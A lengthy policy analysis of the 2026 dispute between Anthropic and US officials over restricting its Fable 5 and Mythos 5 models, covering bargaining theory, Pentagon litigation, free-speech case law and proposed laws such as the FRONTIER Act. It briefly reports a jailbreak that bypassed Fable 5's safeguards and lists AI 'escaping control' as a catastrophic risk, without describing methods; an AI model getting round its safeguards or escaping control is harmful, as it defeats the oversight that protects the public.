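Anthropic said in May that its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was over $47 billion, or about $129 million a day. The company hasn't said how much of its revenue depended on the two models it withdrew in June. If the share was 10%, which is purely an assumption, the 18-day stop cost about $230 million. The figure would be about $115 million at 5% and nearly $700 million at 30%.

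Ten per cent could easily be too high, since Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could go back to older Claude models. It could also be too low if some customers switched to a competitor for good. But $230 million is only about half a per cent of a year's revenue, so Anthropic could have survived a much longer stop if lost sales had been its only worry.

The pending share sale probably mattered more. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks before Lutnick's letter, and its latest valuation was above $900 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times. If the dispute had lowered that valuation by 1%, the owners would have lost $9 billion on paper, nearly 40 times the estimated loss of revenue. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion in November at $83 a share.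 That implies that it sold roughly 980 million shares, so a price 24 cents lower would have cost Anthropic as much as the whole stop did on the 10% assumption.

The effect of delay on the government is harder to measure. Officials don't lose revenue when a model is offline, but Anthropic had disabled Mythos 5 for American defenders as well as foreign users. The administration therefore had its own reason to bring Mythos back quickly and less reason to hurry with Fable, which may be one reason Mythos came back first.

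### Bargaining when one side can wait

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model of how unequal patience affects a bargain. Two sides have to divide something of fixed value. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or waits a round and makes a counteroffer. They alternate until one accepts. Each side has a patience factor, which is the share of a deal's value that remains after one round of waiting. A company with a factor of 0.90 would be equally happy with $90 now or $100 a round later.

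The proposer can do no better than offer the other side exactly what it would get by waiting. Suppose the company proposes first and keeps a share x, and the government would keep y when its turn came. Write d1 for the company's patience and d2 for the government's. The government accepts if its share, 1 − x, is worth as much as y one round later, so 1 − x = d2·y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = d1·x. Solving the two equations gives the first proposer's share:

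x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

In a simple example, the two sides divide 100 places on a list of trusted partners, each wants to fill as many as it can, and the company makes the first offer. If the company's patience is 0.90 and the government's is 0.99, the company gets 0.01/0.109, or about 9 places. If both have a patience of 0.95, it gets about 51, slightly more than half because it goes first. In the unequal case, the company's share would fall only from about 9 places to 8 if the government made the first offer, so patience matters much more than who goes first.

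The length of a bargaining round doesn't matter much either. When rounds are very short, the split depends only on how fast each side loses value by waiting. A company that loses value ten times as fast as the government gets about one-eleventh of what they are bargaining over. These figures don't measure Anthropic's or OpenAI's real patience, but they show why officials can get most of what they want without a strong legal case if waiting hurts them much less than it hurts the company.

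The model describes the June talks poorly because it predicts that the two sides will agree immediately. In the model, each side knows how patient the other is and what will happen if they disagree, so neither gains by waiting. Anthropic and the administration knew much less. They disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and nobody could say with confidence whether a court would uphold the letter. If each side had thought it had a 70% chance of winning in court, both might have preferred litigation to any settlement on offer.

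The two sides in Rubinstein's paper also bargain over only one deal. Anthropic will have to deal with many of the same officials over its next model, and Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. A company might therefore refuse a small concession because it would set a precedent, or accept a bad one to preserve goodwill. Officials have similar concerns, since other developers are watching how they treat Anthropic.

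Finally, the model assumes that the two sides can divide whatever they are arguing about. They can divide places on a list or days of testing, but some demands, such as the one at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, are hard to divide.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Most of the documented history of that dispute comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

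That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

The department had a serious argument too. It didn't want a supplier to decide which lawful operations it could carry out. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on such a call. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits on the government's version of Claude and couldn't see what the department asked the model, so it had to rely on the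 department to follow the contract.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and anyone affiliated with his department. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because Hegseth would be calling the company a danger to national security while treating it as essential.

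Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here." The department sent formal designations under two statutes the same day.

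The sums help explain why Hegseth went far beyond cancelling a contract. An agreement worth up to $100 million a year would have been about 0.2% of Anthropic's May run rate, so losing it would hardly have forced the company to give up a founding principle. A boycott by every defence contractor was a much greater threat. Anthropic told the court that it might lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns.

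### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington on 9 March, because challenges under one of the two statutes go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March Lin suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation challenged in her court. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, describing the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Defence contractors therefore couldn't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, MeriTalk explained.

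On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond before they acted. The department's only justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. In the memo, Michael warned of hidden backdoors, but the government later backed away from that claim and did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it couldn't alter or shut down a deployed model. Michael had also written that the risk rose because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

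The government argued that it would have acted even if Amodei had said nothing in public, because Anthropic had refused its terms. Lin rejected this, partly because the department had accepted the same two limits for years while praising Claude and clearing the company for classified work. But she left the department free to buy AI from another company.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's views on regulation. The judges noted that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), they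 had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but the outcome under their statute depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they apply different statutes. The one Lin applied concerns an adversary that might sabotage or subvert a system. The other also covers a supplier that might "otherwise manipulate" a product, which the majority read to include training a model to refuse certain tasks. The majority had a point, because Anthropic couldn't change a model after delivery but could train different limits into the next one. But the same reasoning could apply to every major developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests.

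Anthropic made that objection on 13 October in a petition for rehearing by the panel or the full court. It argued that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court hadn't announced a decision by late November.

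### Whether winning in court helped

On 1 September, five days after Lin ruled for Anthropic, Lutnick said the company was "back on the right side". The reason he gave Axios was its cooperation, and Tom Brown's diplomacy seems to have done more than the ruling to change the administration's attitude.

The Pentagon didn't change its mind. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Two weeks after the ruling, it was set to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). In November, Michael was still calling the company a risk and complained that its terms ruled out "battlefield management" and weapons development, which is much broader than the two limits Lin's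 order describes.

Anthropic's first victory did not deter other officials. Eleven weeks after Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures, Lutnick restricted the company's models under a different statute and through a different department.

The lawsuits were still worth bringing. Without the March injunction, Anthropic would have been negotiating with Lutnick in June while banned from the whole federal government and cut off from every company that sells to the military. It would also have had to sell its shares under those conditions. The litigation protected Anthropic's revenue, which preserved some of its ability to wait, but there is little sign that it gave the company more influence over when it could release a model.

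Officials may also have learned from the ruling to say less in public, because Lin relied heavily on what Trump and Hegseth had posted online. An official who wants the same result next time could make a phone call instead, which would leave a judge with much less evidence.

### When pressure becomes unlawful

Officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it, but they violate the First Amendment if they try to suppress speech by threatening to use government power, even without a formal order. The Supreme Court established this in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission couldn't ban books, but it told distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers later visited to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The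 Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, although ignoring the notices would have broken no law.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to financial regulation. The National Rifle Association claimed Maria Vullo, New York's top financial regulator, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its support for gun rights. In one meeting, she allegedly offered to overlook an insurer's other violations if it cooperated. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the alleged conduct, if proven, would violate the First Amendment. In such cases, courts look at the official's wording and tone, their power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

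Lutnick's call to Sam Altman about GPT-5.6 meets some of these conditions, because Lutnick had power over exports and had just used it against a competitor. But no published account of the call mentions a threat. OpenAI would also have to show that officials were trying to suppress speech, but they wanted to delay the product because it was good at hacking. It is also uncertain whether releasing a model counts as speech.

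The Pentagon case was much easier to fit into this body of law. Anthropic had criticised the department in public, officials complained about the criticism, and Hegseth told other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic, much as Vullo allegedly told insurers to stop dealing with the NRA. Lin cited *Vullo* when she rejected the government's claim that the contract dispute involved no protected speech. But two appeals judges saw the same facts as an ordinary disagreement about contract terms.

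Companies seldom sue over informal pressure, partly because they would need to prove what somebody said on a private call. Even if they win, they may get little compensation. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Vullo*, for example, a lower court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted. A company that sues can also expect the same officials, or their colleagues, to review its next model.

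Time is another reason to negotiate rather than sue, though its importance varies. Anthropic waited 171 days for its final judgment from Lin. Keeping Fable and Mythos offline that long would have cost it about $2.2 billion on the 10% assumption. But it got an injunction against the Pentagon in 17 days, about as long as the talks with Lutnick took. Limited court review was a bigger obstacle in June. Congress had sharply restricted review of export decisions, so Anthropic couldn't count on a similar injunction.

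That leaves customers and other third parties to bring some of the cases. In *Bantam Books*, the distributor had received the notices, but publishers sued. Legion LegalTech, a customer, challenged Lutnick's June letter while Anthropic negotiated.

### The worry that companies have too much power

Some of the administration's supporters think the real danger is that the government depends too much on its suppliers. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, criticises Lin for ignoring the uncertainty that arises when a "mission-critical" supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but shouldn't supply an essential product and then decide how soldiers use it.

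Some evidence supports this concern. According to Freedom Bunker, the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after talks with Anthropic had collapsed. On 5 March the department gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products. That deadline would have fallen on 1 September, but on 11 September the department was still moving its classified work off them. The injunction may have slowed the removal, but the department also seems to have found Claude hard to replace.

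The government depends on companies for knowledge as well as products. CAISI is small, and developers understand their own models better than any outside tester. When officials needed a way to judge jailbreaks, Anthropic and its industry partners began drafting one. This dependence creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. People also move between the two sides. Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the defence secretary, now leads OpenAI's national security strategy work, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such moves can spread expertise, but they give officials a reason to stay on good terms with future employers.

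Still, no single company seems able to hold out for long by withholding its product. The Pentagon had at least three other developers available, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it switch. Companies have done better when officials were writing rules for all of them. In May and June, industry objections coincided with a postponed signing and a cut in the government's review period from 90 days to 30. When Lutnick acted against Anthropic alone, he got its models taken offline within hours.

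The companies are also only partly united. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, but only in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, alerted the government to the jailbreak. When a rival is in trouble, a company has to choose between defending a common interest and gaining customers.

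Favouritism is a separate danger, whether companies are strong or weak. Officials who negotiate privately, without published criteria, can be gentler with companies that flatter or fund the administration. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities in Congress will examine companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom project. The law firm, which represents Anthropic against the Pentagon, also advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. No public evidence shows that a donation changed a release decision, but an honest official would have trouble proving that none did without a published standard to compare the decision with.

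### Rivals, smaller firms and open models

OpenAI gained most visibly from Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, announcing its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban. More surprisingly, OpenAI says it got similar limits, stating in July that its contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast.

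If the limits are equivalent, the Pentagon objected mostly to Anthropic's public defiance. But the details may differ. OpenAI says companies should help inform decisions about military use but "not make them alone", and Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo. The Pentagon may also have been more willing to accept limits from a supplier that didn't insist on approving exceptions.

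When officials restrict one company's model, its rivals' advantage may not last, because officials can also restrict the next strong model. OpenAI had only two weeks to benefit from Fable's absence before the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6.

There is no well-documented case from 2026 of officials holding back a small developer's model, probably because few small developers could build one that reached the NSA's threshold. A small company with such a model would be in a weak position. With one product and a few months of cash, its patience might be 0.80 instead of 0.90, and Rubinstein's formula would give it a share of about 5% against the same government. It also couldn't easily keep a technical team in Washington or pay for two lawsuits at once.

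For now, small firms suffer mainly as customers and suppliers. Lin's order quotes a brief in which trade associations described cancelled contracts, frozen partnerships and government contractors that had to rebuild products containing Claude. These firms took no part in the negotiations and could not shorten them.

Before publication, developers of open models may be more exposed than Anthropic was, because export controls fit the transfer of model weights much better than they fit online access. After publication, officials have almost nothing left to threaten them with. The government therefore has a strong reason to intervene early, and the developer has a reason to publish without warning. For now, the reported exemption of open models from the August framework keeps this conflict from arising.

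An open developer also has less to offer. Once it releases the weights, agencies can download the model without asking, so it can't trade early access for better terms. But its customers are better protected from the bargaining. A German firm that relied on Fable 5 lost access overnight on 12 June, while a firm running an open model on its own computers would have kept its model.

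## Proposals to replace case-by-case deals with law

Congress could keep the review of frontier models voluntary, give the government a defined power to restrict models, or require developers to get approval before every major release. The Congressional Research Service presented nearly the same options to lawmakers in July 2026, shortly after Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic.

### The case for each option

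The administration prefers voluntary review because it thinks binding rules would slow American developers in their race with China. In March it published a legislative framework that opposed a single rule-making body for AI, left regulators to handle AI in their own sectors, and asked Congress to override state laws on how companies develop models, according to Gold in *The White House just laid out how it wants to regulate AI*. GPT-5.6 is probably the best evidence for voluntary review. Officials asked for limits, got them and lifted them 13 days later, when an agency would barely have begun to draft a regulation. Officials can also drop a voluntary arrangement that turns out to be a mistake without waiting for Congress to repeal a law.

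Supporters of a statute reply that the government is restricting models anyway. Critics such as Conner call the current practice de facto licensing, but it lacks the published standard, deadline and right of appeal that licensing laws normally include. Even assuming the June restrictions on Anthropic were justified, the Institute for Law & AI objects that officials were caught by surprise, relied on powers not designed for frontier AI, and gave the company no due process. It wants Congress to fix this as soon as possible. The sponsors of the main House bills add, in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that the rules have to last through changes of Congress and administration.

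Mandatory approval would require developers to show that a model was safe enough before the public could use it. This matters most for open-weight models, because developers can't recall them after release. The bill closest to this proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would forbid companies to deploy the most advanced systems unless they took part in a testing programme at the Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations.

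Nobody has a test good enough to base approval on. CAISI has no pass mark, and a regulator without one might delay every model or approve them all. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a compromise in which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but couldn't block it, and the developer could launch if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute points out that this requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

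### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the most detailed proposal for a power to halt a model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute by helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious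 crime largely by itself, or escaping control.

The bill defines "imminent" broadly, as a "present or impending" risk, so the risk has to be present but the disaster doesn't have to be close. A Secretary could argue that any model capable of helping with a catastrophic attack meets the definition as soon as it goes on sale.

An order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination, gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, and issues a provisional order. He can skip the notice if the danger is too urgent, but he has to explain why in writing.
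2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then share all the information he relied on, show that adequate evidence supports the order, and decide within 30 days.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary needs a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and he needs new findings each time he renews it.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Appeals go to the D.C. Circuit.

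The developer can also ask the Secretary to lift the order at any time, and he must answer within 14 days. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it. A company that disobeys an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and anyone who wilfully disobeys could go to prison for up to 10 years.

These are real safeguards, but they are weak in the first six weeks. The Secretary or his appointee runs the hearing, and until there is a final order, courts can review a provisional one only on constitutional claims. He could therefore keep a model off the market for 45 days and let the order lapse without a judge examining his reasons, though he couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The only orders he would have to publish are final ones, although congressional committees would get a copy of any order within three days.

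The bill would make these orders the only lawful way for anyone in the government, including the President, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. But the reason Lutnick gave in June was that foreign military intelligence might get Anthropic's models. A future Secretary could give the same reason, deny acting on a catastrophic risk, and keep using export controls. A judge might not believe that denial, since the bill bans other restrictions based even "in substantial part" on such a risk.

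The text is also unclear about whether a model is dangerous if rival models can do the same things, the question that divided Anthropic and the officials. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", which seems to favour Anthropic's comparison with other models. But a separate exception for public information applies only if the source is not a foundation model, a broad class that includes Claude and ChatGPT. Somebody would have to settle this before the Secretary and a developer could agree on what they were measuring.

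Some supporters think the power comes too late. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, praised the bill but asked for ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis, observes that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. The bill's loose definition of "imminent" partly addresses this concern but makes the bill more worrying for developers.

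### What companies would have to disclose

Most of the bill is about finding problems before anyone needs an emergency order. The duties it places on developers increase with their size, as the table shows. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous three years.

| Developer | Threshold | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
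| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; get a yearly outside audit; register with Commerce |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Get an assessment from a licensed verifier at least every six months |

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, defends the spending thresholds as a way to spare smaller innovators from red tape. The thresholds do little for a small company that trains a very large model, because the emergency power covers every frontier developer, regardless of spending.

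A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers, private organisations independent of the AI industry. They would judge whether a company had reduced its risks to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is generous because a developer that expects its model to cure diseases could use that benefit to justify a considerable danger.

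After each assessment, the company would have 14 days to say what it was doing about the verifier's recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill sets no penalty for a company that openly declines a recommended change, though the Under Secretary's regulations could make some changes compulsory.

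Fathom argues that competing verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress to change the law. The Institute for Security and Technology, discussing a similar idea, suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers. That seems right for the next year or two. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would have a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Regular assessments might therefore not start until about 18 months after the bill became law, but the emergency power has no such delay.

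### Putting CAISI into law

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft would establish CAISI by statute and so give it authorisation from Congress, which it still lacks, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces the CAISI provisions to another bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026.

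The draft would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, more than six times CAISI's recent funding. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, and the section establishing the office would expire after three years. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would have the right to take part in any White House process on AI policy. That right would have been useful in June, when CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decision on Anthropic.

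Two less prominent provisions would probably affect release negotiations more. One would bar all government bodies from using information a company gives CAISI about an activity to regulate that activity. This addresses developers' fear of handing Commerce evidence against their models. But if a test revealed a danger, officials might have to find the evidence again by other means. The text is unclear on whether the ban covers CAISI's own test results.

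The other provision would forbid CAISI to publish a company's information without the company's consent. Companies would share more under that rule, but the public might still learn little about American models. Writing CAISI into law would protect its existence but might not end the secrecy that Senator Ted Budd complained about.

In the draft, CAISI's director, rather than an Under Secretary, would license the verifiers, and companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would need an audit every six months. The standard is the same comparison of benefits and catastrophic risks. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident, a deadline the FRONTIER Act cuts to 72 hours. They could comment on the Secretary's regulations in advance and, as with other federal rules, challenge them in court.

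The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills because as many as eight committees could claim jurisdiction over it. The House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it in July, but none of them had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### Independent assessors under the June order

Some reforms wouldn't need Congress. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes two changes to how agencies carry out the June order. Liu shares the objection that the NSA both sets and applies the standard for covered models.

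Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint independent assessors from among its federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These nonprofits do long-term work for the government, already have secure facilities and technical staff, and don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

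The assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government. Liu's suggestions include the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that the NSA sponsors. Its scientists might catch a technical mistake, but their review would do little to reassure a developer who thought the NSA was biased.

Liu acknowledges that another assessor would take time and money, but argues that existing contracts and facilities make this manageable. She doesn't estimate the delay. If the assessment took 10 days of the 30-day window, agencies would have 20 left for everything else, unless they did some of that work during the assessment. A longer window would bring back the companies' objection to the 90-day draft.

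Under the second change, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A regional hospital network or a small electricity company could then see whether it qualified and complain if officials passed it over. This would be easier than the first change, and the administration could do it now without changing the classified benchmark.

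### Where officials can already stop a release

European regulators have stronger legal power over releases than American regulators do. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

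Under the EU's AI Act, developers don't need the European Commission's approval to launch. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Before the Commission imposes a measure, the company normally has at least 10 working days to respond, though the Commission can move faster in an emergency. The company can then challenge the measure in the EU courts. Counting from 12 June, Anthropic would have had until at least 26 June to respond, but a regulator as alarmed as Lutnick would probably have used the emergency exception.

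New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general can sue developers that don't comply. An earlier version would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers dropped the ban in amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul.

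Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill shortly before the federal draft came out, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill adds outside audits, in which an auditor can report that a company has broken its own safety plan. Such a report may embarrass the company or expose it to a lawsuit, but the audit doesn't block a launch.

Federal law might soon replace these state rules. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Under the June draft, the override of state rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, but the July bill sets no expiry date.

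### The White House Accord

The voluntary alternative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with Trump on 29 September. It commits them to internal controls on their models, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee compliance. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

Nobody can enforce the Accord in court. It is neither a regulation nor a government contract, and no statute penalizes breaking it. A company could miss the 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor and face only bad publicity and the President's anger, though under this administration, avoiding his anger may be a considerable incentive to comply.

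A false claim of compliance would carry more legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and shareholders can sue listed companies, which now include Anthropic, over misleading statements. WilmerHale therefore advises companies to check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

The Accord's best feature is speed, because the companies should have auditors before Congress could pass a law. But the quality of an audit depends on terms that the announced deadlines don't specify. The FRONTIER Act would bar a large developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, prohibit fees that depend on the result, and require the developer to publish a redacted report. The Accord also doesn't restrain the government, so a company could meet every commitment and still get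 a letter like the one Lutnick sent in June.

### The Anthropic case under each option

Amazon found the Fable 5 bypass after the launch, so even with advance approval, officials would have needed a way to withdraw that approval. Drug law, which Kevin Hassett suggested as a template in May, lets the health secretary suspend an approved drug immediately if it is an imminent hazard. The manufacturer then gets an expedited hearing. The table's row on approval assumes Congress would copy this procedure.

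| Option | Notice | Reasons | Deadline | Appeal | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened in June | Calls the same afternoon | Verbal evidence, then a letter that gave no evidence | None | Very limited court review | None by the government |
| June order with the Federation of American Scientists' changes | No new right | No new right, but an outside assessment before launch | 30 days for review; none for a later restriction | No new right | Criteria for trusted partners |
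| CAISI established by law | No new right | No new right, but limits on using company data | None | No new right | Company data only with consent |
| FRONTIER Act | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless too urgent | In writing, with the evidence available at a hearing | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Hearing at Commerce; court after a final order | Final orders, with redactions |
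| Approval modelled on drug law | Prompt, but possibly after the suspension | A finding of imminent hazard | No fixed limit | Expedited hearing, then an appeals court | Notice if the approval is withdrawn |
| White House Accord | None | None | None | None | None |

The FRONTIER Act offers the most complete procedure, but it might not have brought Fable back any sooner. Under the act, Lutnick could still have declared an emergency and taken the model offline on 12 June. If Anthropic had asked him on 13 June to lift the order, he would have had until 27 June to answer, three days before he actually lifted the controls. A hearing requested the same day could have lasted until 13 July.

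The bill would have helped Anthropic mainly by requiring Lutnick to explain the danger in writing, show the company the evidence at a hearing, and say what it had to do to get its models back. The bill also lets the Secretary define a restriction by a model's safeguards, so an order could have suspended Fable until Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique. Americans and foreigners would then have regained access at the same time.

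He probably could not have justified a final order unless the bypass really gave access to all of Mythos's abilities. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the bypass added little, if any, risk of a billion-dollar disaster.

A statute also wouldn't end private bargaining. Officials who could lawfully suspend a model for 45 days might find it even easier to get what they wanted through informal requests. If the bill had been law, OpenAI could in principle have used its ban on other restrictions to challenge the request about GPT-5.6, but it would probably have preferred a two-week preview to a lawsuit.

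### What the midterms change

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate on 3 November. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. New federal rules are now more likely, and so are proposals stronger than the FRONTIER Act. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for mandatory incident reporting, AI liability rules and government authority to halt the release of catastrophically risky models.

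Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues relay. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal law. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. He had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but a vote this year now looks unlikely. Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January will have to be reintroduced.

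The override of state laws is the main point of disagreement. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed it when the draft was released, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, DLA Piper reported. But the White House has wanted a broad override since March, and Trahan's narrower version may lose her the Republican support she needs.

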